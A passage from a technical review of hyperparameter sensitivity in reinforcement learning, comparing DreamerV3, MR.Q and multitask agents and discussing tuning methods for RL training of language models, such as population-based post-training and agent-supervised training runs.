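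The outer loop's hyperparameters are harder to tune than ordinary ones because each trial requires a full discovery run. Gaspard chose shorter agent lifetimes than DiscoRL's mainly to save money and could not afford to test the design of the random games. Goldie and colleagues did not tune the outer loop in their 2025 comparison, which they describe as standard practice. A published rule may therefore perform much worse than the best rule its method could produce.

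This move brings STACX limited benefit, because anyone who trains an agent also runs the outer loop and has to set its values. With a frozen rule, one group runs the outer loop and everyone else can use the result. The amount of experience needed to find the rule can even be reasonable. DiscoRL's best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three full training runs. A tuner with the 32-run budget used in ARLBench would need about ten times as much for each game and would have to start again for the next one. This comparison favors DiscoRL, since backpropagating through updates adds computation to each step, and the 600 million steps exclude any earlier attempts made while designing the procedure.

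The saving is real only if the rule then works in new environments with little tuning. Disco103 tolerates different reward scales, which suggests that a learned rule can replace some of the adjustments users would otherwise make by hand, though the failures on Pong and Breakout suggest that it cannot replace all of them. Goldie and colleagues propose using the sensitivity measure of Adkins, Bowling and White to find out whether algorithms written by language models need more tuning than hand-designed ones. Applying the same measure to Disco103 and PPO, in environments that neither was designed on and with equally wide search ranges, would show how much tuning a learned rule saves its users.

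## Benchmarks of algorithms run with one fixed configuration

Researchers can try to design an algorithm that works well on many tasks with the same hyperparameters, instead of tuning it for each one. Older algorithms were more specialised. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro et al., 2025) compares the usual settings of Rainbow, which is mostly run on Atari, with those of TD3, a refinement of DDPG for simulated robots. TD3's learning rate is 16 times as high as Rainbow's. Newer algorithms such as DreamerV3 and MR.Q score well on more than 100 tasks with almost no changes to their settings. These results show that one configuration can work widely, but the choice of configuration may still matter a lot.

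### How DreamerV3 learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a paper in *Nature*, describe DreamerV3. It learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on experience that the model generates. The core of the model has three parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

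Here x is the observation, a the action, h a memory of earlier steps and z a compact code for the current step. The last part predicts z from h alone, so the model can keep running without new observations. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

DreamerV3 trains its policy on simulated sequences of about 15 steps, each starting from a stored moment. At each step, the actor picks an action and the world model predicts what follows. The critic estimates the rewards beyond the last simulated step. In the real environment, the agent follows the actor without planning ahead.

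### Keeping signals on a common scale

With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the error, so a reward of 5,000 can cause an update about 1,000 times as large as a reward of 5. DreamerV3's reward predictor and critic avoid this by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of values, spaced more and more widely away from zero. If two neighbouring values are 1.7 and 6.4, a target of 5 becomes 30% on the first and 70% on the second, which average to 5. The gradient for the network's output i is then

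$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where p is the predicted probability and y the target probability. This always lies between −1 and 1, however large the reward.

The actor maximises the average of

$$\frac{R - v}{\max(1, S)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s) + \eta H$$

where R is the imagined return, v the critic's estimate, H the policy's entropy and S the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If every reward grows tenfold, so do R, v and S. The fraction stays the same as long as S was at least 1, so one entropy coefficient (η = 0.0003) can serve tasks with very different rewards. Below 1, DreamerV3 does not rescale, because that would amplify noise when rewards are rare. A task with extremely small rewards could therefore still need a different coefficient.

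Earlier world models also needed a different loss weight for visually complex scenes than for simple ones. DreamerV3 uses one small weight and stops optimising two terms of the loss once they are low enough. Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, and average performance fell most without this treatment of the world model's loss. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others.

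### DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested DreamerV3 in eight domains, training a new agent for each task. The scores below come from their preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. The third column gives a strong specialised competitor.

| Benchmark and measure | DreamerV3 | Specialised method | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games, median % of human score | 830 | MuZero, 693 | 180 |
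| ProcGen, 16 games, normalised mean | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 | 42.8 |
| DMLab, 30 3D tasks, capped mean % of human score | 71.4 | IMPALA with ten times the data, 66.3 | 35.9 |
| Atari with two hours of play, 26 games, median % of human score | 49 | TWM, 51 | 2 |
| Robot control from images, 20 tasks, mean out of 1,000 | 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 | 94 |
| BSuite, 23 small diagnostic tasks, mean % | 66 | Bootstrapped DQN, 60 | 49 |
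| Minecraft, return | 9.1 | IMPALA, 7.1 | 5.1 |

The *Nature* version repeats some of these tests under different conditions. For robot control from numerical observations, it adds a strong competitor, TD-MPC2, and describes DreamerV3 as matching the best methods, whereas the preprint described it as beating them.

An algorithm with a high average score can still fail on individual tasks. On Deep Sea, a test of exploration in BSuite, DreamerV3 scored 0, while Bootstrapped DQN scored a perfect 1. On the ProcGen game Bigfish, DreamerV3 scored 8.6 and PPG scored 31.3.

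"One configuration" also slightly overstates how much was fixed. In the preprint, the replay ratio (here, the number of steps replayed in training per step collected) ranged from 32 on Atari to 1,024 on BSuite, and the network had 12 million parameters for robot control and 200 million elsewhere. Higher replay ratios and larger networks both improved results in Hafner and colleagues' tests on the survival game Crafter and a DMLab task, so these settings may mainly trade computing time for performance, but someone with a new task still has to choose them.

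The Minecraft results are the best evidence that DreamerV3's default configuration transfers. Each agent took about nine GPU days to train, too long for extensive tuning, so Hafner and colleagues used the defaults. The agent had to find 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, while IMPALA and Rainbow found none, even though Hafner and colleagues had tuned both algorithms' learning rates and entropy settings for this game. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers had also made blocks break faster, because an untrained agent would almost never hold down one button for hundreds of steps.

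### MR.Q: predictions without imagined experience

MR.Q, an algorithm from Fujimoto and colleagues, uses a world model's predictions only to learn a useful encoding of the agent's situation. It trains an encoder to predict the next state's encoding, the reward and whether the episode ends. The policy and value function then learn from encodings of real experience. The encodings have the same form whether the agent receives images or lists of numbers, so most of the algorithm can stay the same across tasks.

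Fujimoto and colleagues trained a separate MR.Q agent on each of 118 environments, with one set of hyperparameters and ten seeds. MR.Q had the best average scores on 28 robot control tasks, both from images and from numerical observations. On five other robot tasks, it scored slightly below TD7, a specialist algorithm. On Atari, it beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow but lost to DreamerV3, whose model had 40 times as many parameters.

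DreamerV3, run with its default hyperparameters, scored below TD3 on the five robot tasks and failed to learn the tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. DreamerV3's own benchmark had no dogs or humanoids among its 20 control tasks. A configuration that works on more than 150 tasks can thus fail on new ones from the same simulator. It is unknown whether retuning would have fixed this, because the cause could be the algorithm itself rather than its hyperparameters.

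Fujimoto and colleagues also changed parts of MR.Q one at a time, including two that handle reward size. Switching the reward-prediction loss to squared error may have helped slightly on the five robot tasks (+0.10, where TD3 scores 1) but reduced the Atari score by 0.79, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Removing the step that rescales value targets by the average reward had no clear effect on any benchmark, so of the two, only the original reward loss was clearly necessary for the shared configuration.

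### One agent for many tasks

DreamerV3 and MR.Q show that one configuration can train many single-task agents. A harder goal is to train one agent that performs all the tasks. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) reported results for separate agents trained on individual tasks and for one agent trained on 80 tasks. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) also used a set of 80 tasks, with 12 robot bodies.

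*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) trained one agent, Newt, on 200 tasks, including robot control, navigation and arcade games. Newt receives a written description of each task and chooses actions by planning with a world model. It outperformed versions of PPO and TD3 trained on the same tasks.

Newt's configuration was not completely fixed, because each task had its own discount factor. Episode lengths differ too much between tasks for a single value, so Hansen and colleagues used each domain's usual value or estimated one with a simple rule. Newt also learned from demonstrations by separately trained specialist agents, with 10 to 40 demonstrations per task. Its success therefore doesn't show that one agent could have learned all 200 tasks equally well from scratch.

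In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single MR.Q agent on 200 tasks. It learned faster than Newt, scoring 0.11 against 0.08 after two million steps, but the two finished with similar scores. On 28 tasks left out of training, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt 0.09 before any further training, so neither could do much on an unfamiliar task at first. After 200,000 steps of extra training on each task, MR.Q averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55. MR.Q scored higher on 17 of the 28 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, MR.Q would score higher on at least 17 tasks about one time in six.

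Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that a simple version of TD3 matched or beat Newt in all four domains where they compared the two. Most of this comparison used 10 million training steps, while Hansen and colleagues had trained Newt for 100 million, which suggests that Newt's settings may not suit short training.

Sharing an agent can also help some tasks while hurting others. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compared one agent, ScaleZero, with 26 specialists on 26 Atari games. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median, partly because it did poorly on a few unusual or hard-to-explore games.

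### What a good fixed score leaves open

An algorithm's designers may have chosen its fixed configuration using the same benchmarks on which they report results. Fujimoto and colleagues say they looked for design choices that worked across benchmarks, and they tested variants on the same four benchmarks they used for the main results. Hafner and colleagues mention that several other ways of balancing reward and exploration had no stable hyperparameters across domains, so they had also compared alternatives on more than one domain. This is a sensible way to design a general algorithm, but it moves the tuning to an earlier stage, and the reported scores may overestimate performance on new domains.

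The baselines may also have had less tuning. Hafner and colleagues did tune PPO's learning rate, entropy coefficient and batch size for good results across domains, and it matched a highly tuned published version on ProcGen, so it is a reasonable baseline when each algorithm gets only one configuration. But PPO discards its data after each batch, so a limit of one million steps on the control tasks puts it at a disadvantage. It also runs about ten times as fast as DreamerV3 at a replay ratio of 32, and could collect much more experience in the same computing time.

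DreamerV3 can also be the undertuned baseline. On the survival game Craftax-classic, *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports that its method scores 69.7% after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3. Several of the newer method's design choices were made to use this game's data efficiently, so the gap may partly reflect specialisation.

Even if the comparisons were fair, these benchmarks would not measure hyperparameter sensitivity, because they report only scores from fixed configurations. Suppose DreamerV3 averages 0.80 with its fixed configuration and would average 0.95 if tuned for each task, while PPO averages 0.50 and would average 0.60. DreamerV3 scores higher in both cases, but it is also more sensitive, since tuning would add 0.15 to its average and only 0.10 to PPO's.

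These benchmarks also give little information about nearby configurations. If doubling DreamerV3's learning rate made it fail on half the tasks, the published scores would be the same. Omi and colleagues point out that repeating one configuration and trying others answer different questions, so more seeds would not help. DreamerV3 did well at six network sizes with the same learning rate and batch size, which is some evidence of robustness, but this was tested on only two tasks.

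Compute is one obstacle to a proper sweep. Testing 50 configurations on five tasks with five seeds takes 1,250 runs. At the preprint's 7.7 GPU days per Atari run, the sweep would take about 9,600 GPU days. On the control tasks, where a run with the smaller network takes at most 0.3 GPU days, it would take under 400.

### Do DreamerV3's scaling methods reduce sensitivity?

The most direct evidence comes from the PPO experiment by Adkins, Bowling and White. None of DreamerV3's scaling methods, such as symlog value targets, clearly reduced hyperparameter sensitivity, and percentile scaling increased it.

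One reply is that these methods were parts of a different algorithm, DreamerV3, which combines them with a world model, a replay buffer and much larger networks. The PPO experiment also apparently left out an important part of DreamerV3, a critic that limits the size of its gradients by predicting probabilities over fixed values. PPO's critic apparently still minimised a squared error on the compressed targets.

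Another reply is that the range of rewards across five similar robots is too narrow for the methods' benefits to appear. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* raises this possibility for symlog targets and cites earlier work in which symlog helped PPO on Atari when rewards were not clipped. However, that earlier work did not tune hyperparameters, and tuning greatly affected how the variants compared in the robot experiment.

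BSuite tests reward scale more directly, because five of its tasks have both an ordinary version and one with rescaled rewards. The table gives the average scores from the preprint by Hafner and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Ordinary rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 |

DreamerV3 lost much less than the two versions of DQN, which supports the argument about reward range. But PPO's score fell by at most 0.01 on four of the five tasks, and it failed on the fifth under both conditions. Hafner and colleagues ran PPO with ordinary reward normalisation, so an algorithm can tolerate different reward scales without DreamerV3's methods.

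DreamerV3's robustness may come more from its predictive training than from its scaling. Obando-Ceron and colleagues added predictive training to PPO and tested four network sizes on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Ordinary PPO gained little from larger networks and sometimes did worse with them. The version with predictive training scored higher at every size, and its scores depended less on network size. They varied only the network size, so whether predictive training also makes the learning rate or the entropy coefficient easier to choose is still untested.

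## Reports from reinforcement learning of language models

Language models now get much of their skill at mathematics, programming and tool use from RL. One training run can take thousands of GPU hours, so few groups have the compute for the hyperparameter sweeps that researchers run on simulated robots. Existing measurements suggest that hyperparameters matter here too. Two systems from 2026 adjust them automatically during training.

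### How the training works

The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes several responses, called rollouts. A program checks each rollout and gives it a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The learning algorithm then makes above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. In RL terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word).

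GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used relative of PPO, has no value function. It compares each rollout's reward r_i with the rewards of all G rollouts for the same prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This removes GAE lambda and the critic's learning rate but adds G, the number of rollouts per prompt. Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time. If every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 43% of the time with 8 rollouts and 19% with 16. But with a fixed amount of computation, more rollouts per prompt mean fewer prompts.

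The right clip range depends on the loss. GRPO limits the probability ratio of each token, as PPO does, and DAPO sets separate upper and lower limits. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response. CISPO caps the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update. Sensible upper limits on the ratio are about 1.2 to 1.28 for GRPO and DAPO, a few thousandths above 1 for GSPO, and 4 to 8 for CISPO, so a value tuned for GRPO or DAPO will not suit GSPO or CISPO.

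The maximum staleness allowed in the training data is another hyperparameter. Training is faster when some GPUs generate rollouts while others update the model, but the rollouts may then come from a version of the model several updates old.

### Large ablations of training recipes

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU hours comparing such choices, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve maths problems. They fitted a curve to each run's success rate R on held-out problems after C GPU hours:

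$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. Across three repeated runs, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so differences of up to 0.02 counted as noise.

With the DAPO loss, raising the upper clip limit first raised the ceiling and then lowered it, while CISPO performed about the same with caps of 4, 5 and 8. How much a choice mattered also depended on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, however, reversing any one of them, including the precision, left the ceiling within the margin of noise and mainly affected efficiency.

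They also varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 while holding the total batch size fixed. The ceilings ranged only from 0.585 to 0.610. Allowing data to be up to four or eight updates old worked equally well.

Short trials can favor the wrong batch size. The ceiling was 0.610 with 768 rollouts per batch and 0.645 with 2,048. But according to the fitted curves, the smaller-batch run had made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU hours, and the larger-batch run only 15%. A tuner that stopped weak runs early would probably have dropped the better setting. The slower progress with larger batches may also explain why *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports lower peak rewards after raising the batch size from 96 to 768, since its runs lasted at most 500 rounds of data collection.

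Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, tried 1,370 configurations of ten hyperparameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to operate websites, first by having it imitate a larger model and then by RL. The best values depended on how much imitation preceded RL. With little or none, discount factors above 0.9 worked well. After a lot of imitation, a value near 0.5 was better, which gives a horizon of about two steps on tasks that take two to ten. A curriculum of harder tasks helped models without prior imitation and hurt the others.

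Repeating every configuration would have taken too much compute, so Vattikonda and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew runs at random from their results, with replacement, noted the best run in the sample, and repeated this 1,000 times to see which hyperparameter values won most often. Bootstrapping can't fully make up for the missing repeats, because if all runs are equally likely to be drawn, the best run appears in about 63% of the samples and wins all of them, even if its result was due to luck.

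### Defaults, learning rates and sampling

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy users lose by keeping the recommended settings of VeRL, a popular training library, in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They searched over six hyperparameters, including the learning rate, clip range and rollouts per prompt. Their tuner, JF-HPO, runs its trials on a small model from the same family as the target model and stops a trial if rewards collapse. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four sets of maths and general-knowledge questions, with separate tuning for each set. BOHB combines Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband.

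| Model | VeRL settings | Random search | BOHB | JF-HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.8 | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.2 | – | – | 82.9 |

The same defaults were poor for Llama but nearly adequate for Qwen3. On one set of competition maths problems, tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but Qwen3's only from 70% to 72%. A library's defaults may suit the models its developers tested them on.

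Smaller experiments suggest that the learning rate is a common source of trouble. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that RL was more sensitive to it than supervised training, and that poor values made runs two to four times as long. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), which trained a critic as well as a policy, slight changes to either one's learning rate could make training fail, and the critic's rate had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's.

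The way the model samples its rollouts also affects the final reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, excluding the least likely tokens, which together made up 5% of the probability, lowered one model's final reward from 0.884 to 0.764. This exclusion stops the model from exploring unusual continuations.

Some studies found little sensitivity. Performance hardly changed with the learning rate in *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026), but the highest rate tried was only 2.3 times the lowest. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports that the same values of the three hyperparameters specific to its method were nearly optimal for several model sizes and kinds of task. This is better evidence of robustness, though it does not cover the learning rate.

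### Population-based training of language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to this problem in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. Their method, PBPT, trains eight copies of a language model in parallel. Each copy can have its own learning rate, batch size, clip limits, number of rollouts per prompt (from 3 to 16) and number of passes over each batch. The loss can also change between GSPO and RLOO, a simpler method that makes one update per batch of fresh data.

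A learner with small batches finishes more updates per hour than one with large batches, so PBPT compares learners after equal running time. PBPT can change only the bottom two of eight learners, and how it treats each one depends on how far its validation score is below the best. Suppose the best learner scores 70% and the standard deviation of the scores is 4 points. A bottom-two learner at 69% continues unchanged. One at 68% keeps its weights but gets altered hyperparameters. One at 65% copies a strong learner's weights and gets a random mix of both learners' hyperparameters, which PBPT then alters. Each alteration changes about a fifth of the hyperparameters, multiplying or dividing numerical values by 1.1 to 1.5.

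These rules replace learners less readily than ordinary population-based training does, because validation scores are noisy and frequent copying would soon make all eight models alike.

Xu and colleagues compared PBPT with eight independent runs that kept a hand-tuned configuration. Both methods used the same compute, about 2,100 GPU hours each on most benchmarks. The benchmarks include Enigmata, which consists of logic puzzles; Nemotron, which mixes maths, science, programming and instruction-following; and AppWorld, in which the model writes code to operate simulated apps. The table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over the last fifth of training.

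| Test set | Independent runs, average | PBPT, average | Independent run with best validation score | PBPT learner with best validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT had the higher average on every test set and on Gaia2, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. But a user who needs one model would keep the learner with the best validation score. Compared this way, PBPT was barely better on Enigmata and worse on AppWorld's challenge set. Its most consistent benefit was preventing bad runs.

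Xu and colleagues also trained eight learners independently from the same varied starting configurations that PBPT used, which amounts to a random search near the hand-tuned values. On Nemotron, the learner chosen by validation score reached 60.0%, close to PBPT's 62.0%, but PBPT scored far higher on AppWorld.

### Copied weights and changing hyperparameters

Xu and colleagues used Enigmata to separate the effect of copying strong models from the effect of changing hyperparameters. They also repeated the experiment from a deliberately poor configuration, with a higher learning rate and looser clipping. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

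| Method | Hand-tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Copying only | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Copying and changing hyperparameters | 77.6 | 76.4 |

Changing the hyperparameters added nothing when training began from the good start. From the poor start, copying alone recovered 29 points, and changing the hyperparameters added another 6. Doulazmi and colleagues had similarly found in simulated robots that much of the benefit of a population comes from copying good networks.

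The hyperparameters still followed a recognisable schedule. In the Enigmata run from the hand-tuned start, the learning rate rose early and then fell, while the number of rollouts per prompt tended to increase late in training. The population moved from large steps based on noisy estimates that took little compute to smaller steps based on more data. Xu and colleagues suggest that useful learning signals become rarer as the model improves, so late training needs more careful updates. The early rise in the learning rate is notable because population-based training often lowers it too soon. However, the hyperparameters changed unevenly on the way to the best model, and both losses remained in use to the end.

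To test whether the hyperparameters were useful without the population, Xu and colleagues combined the final values from the Nemotron run into one fixed configuration, mostly by taking medians, and trained eight new models with it. The new models beat the original independent runs but not PBPT. They used the final values throughout training, so the experiment did not test the schedule. Replaying the whole schedule might have worked better.

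A second PBPT run on Nemotron averaged 59.8%, close to the first run's 60.6% and well above the independent runs' 49.3%. With a larger model on the same benchmark, PBPT averaged 63.8% and the independent runs averaged 55.0%. The advantage on Nemotron is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the small difference on Enigmata is less certain.

### AI agents that supervise a training run

An AI agent can also make the decisions that PBPT leaves to fixed rules. Agent² (2025) uses a language model to turn a description of a conventional RL task into a working agent, including its algorithm and hyperparameters. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents revise one long training run as it proceeds. The system's name is also the usual abbreviation for the field of automated RL.

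The AutoRL system has eight agents. Four monitor the training statistics, rollouts, evaluation scores and hardware. When one of them reports a problem or a lack of progress, three others each propose a remedy. The three specialise respectively in adjusting existing settings, new mechanisms and finding errors. They criticise and revise the proposals, test code on ordinary processors, and vote. The eighth agent decides whether to apply the winning proposal. It can make some changes during training and others by restarting from a saved checkpoint.

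Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B as it was trained on maths with GRPO. The supervising agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, changed nothing for the first 100 steps. At step 101, they repaired the program that graded multiple-choice answers, which had been matching some options wrongly. They then introduced an entropy bonus and raised it in stages, added a small penalty for repetitive wrong answers, and corrected two reference answers in the training data. Accuracy on 190 monitoring problems never exceeded 29.74% before step 135 and peaked at 41.58% at step 180.

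The unchanged original recipe reached a best score of 31.32% in the same period. A third run, supervised by OpenAI's general coding agent Codex with the same underlying language model, peaked at 32.11%. Tang and colleagues evaluated the AutoRL run every 5 steps and the unchanged one every 10, which gave the AutoRL run more chances to record a high peak. The average of the last five evaluations, which avoids this problem, was 39.37% for the AutoRL system and 29.16% for Codex.

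Part of the difference comes from how the two made changes. Codex had to restart training for each change and spent 122 of its 273 steps repeating earlier parts of the run, while the AutoRL system repeated no steps. The AutoRL system applied 20 changes and withdrew four, while Codex applied six and withdrew three.

The AutoRL system's results also depended on the supervising model. With GLM-5.2 in place of GPT-6.1 Sol, the system peaked at 32.89%, barely above Codex. GLM-5.2 concentrated on the optimiser and reward shaping, while GPT-6.1 Sol looked for mistakes in the grader and the reference answers.

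Of the 131 changes that the agents first proposed with GPT-6.1 Sol, 110 concerned grading or data and 12 concerned numerical settings. Of the 20 changes they applied, 10 concerned grading or data and 9 concerned numerical settings. The agents were not allowed to change the learning rate or batch size, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well AI agents tune the hyperparameters that usually matter most. It does show that a run that seems badly tuned may have a faulty reward, and no learning rate would have fixed the grader in this case.

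Each condition seems to have had one training run, and many changes overlapped. Accuracy first passed its previous maximum six steps after an increase in the entropy bonus, but the grader repair may have contributed. Training a new model with the repaired grader and the original hyperparameters would separate their effects.

Tang and colleagues also applied the system to a larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. In maths training with a deliberately crude grader, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.2% with the system and fell to 56.1% without it. In a programming run that lasted 14.7 days, training recovered from 11 failures. Seven needed only a restart from a checkpoint. For the other four, the agents made changes such as lowering the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.000002, and one of their repairs caused the next failure. The success rate rose from 52.3% to 63.2%, but there was no comparison run.

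Xu and colleagues made preliminary attempts to let a language model choose which learners to copy and what to change in PBPT. They found such systems fragile and very sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

### Tests outside the tuned tasks

Because a language model can attempt almost any task in words, Tang and colleagues could use nine benchmarks to check whether training on one subject affects others. Four of these supplied the problems the agents used to monitor progress, so the best evidence in maths comes from a fifth, which has 400 problems. Qwen3-4B scored 36.8% on it with the AutoRL system and 27.0% with the unchanged recipe. On two programming and two general-knowledge benchmarks, the system's advantage was only 1 to 3 points, which could be chance.

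Codex's run shows that tuning for one subject can damage others. Its Qwen3-4B model did slightly better on some maths benchmarks than the model trained with the unchanged recipe. But it solved 32% of a set of basic programming problems, compared with 63% for the baseline model, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

Vattikonda and colleagues tested their web agents on types of tasks that were not in the training data. On simple web pages, agents trained by imitation and then RL succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for agents trained by imitation alone. On office software, the rates were 28.8% and 26.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The hyperparameter values that worked best were largely the same for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

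These tests concern what one trained model can do. There is less evidence on whether a configuration transfers to a new training task. Khatri and colleagues' recipe also trained well on a mixture of maths and programming and on a much larger model. Xu and colleagues hand-tuned PBPT's starting points separately for each benchmark, yet the settings were almost identical for puzzles, mixed questions, assistant tasks and app control, with the same learning rate and clip limits. This suggests that a shared configuration can at least be a reasonable start. But the independent Nemotron runs used those values and finished 11 points below PBPT, so further tuning may still improve results a lot.

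Xu and colleagues tested their models only on new problems from the benchmark used for tuning, and they reused the Nemotron configuration only on Nemotron. Training eight models on Nemotron with the final hyperparameter values from Enigmata would take about 2,100 GPU hours, roughly 0.5% of what Khatri and colleagues used. If those models also beat the original independent runs, that would show that values tuned with PBPT on one task can be useful on another.
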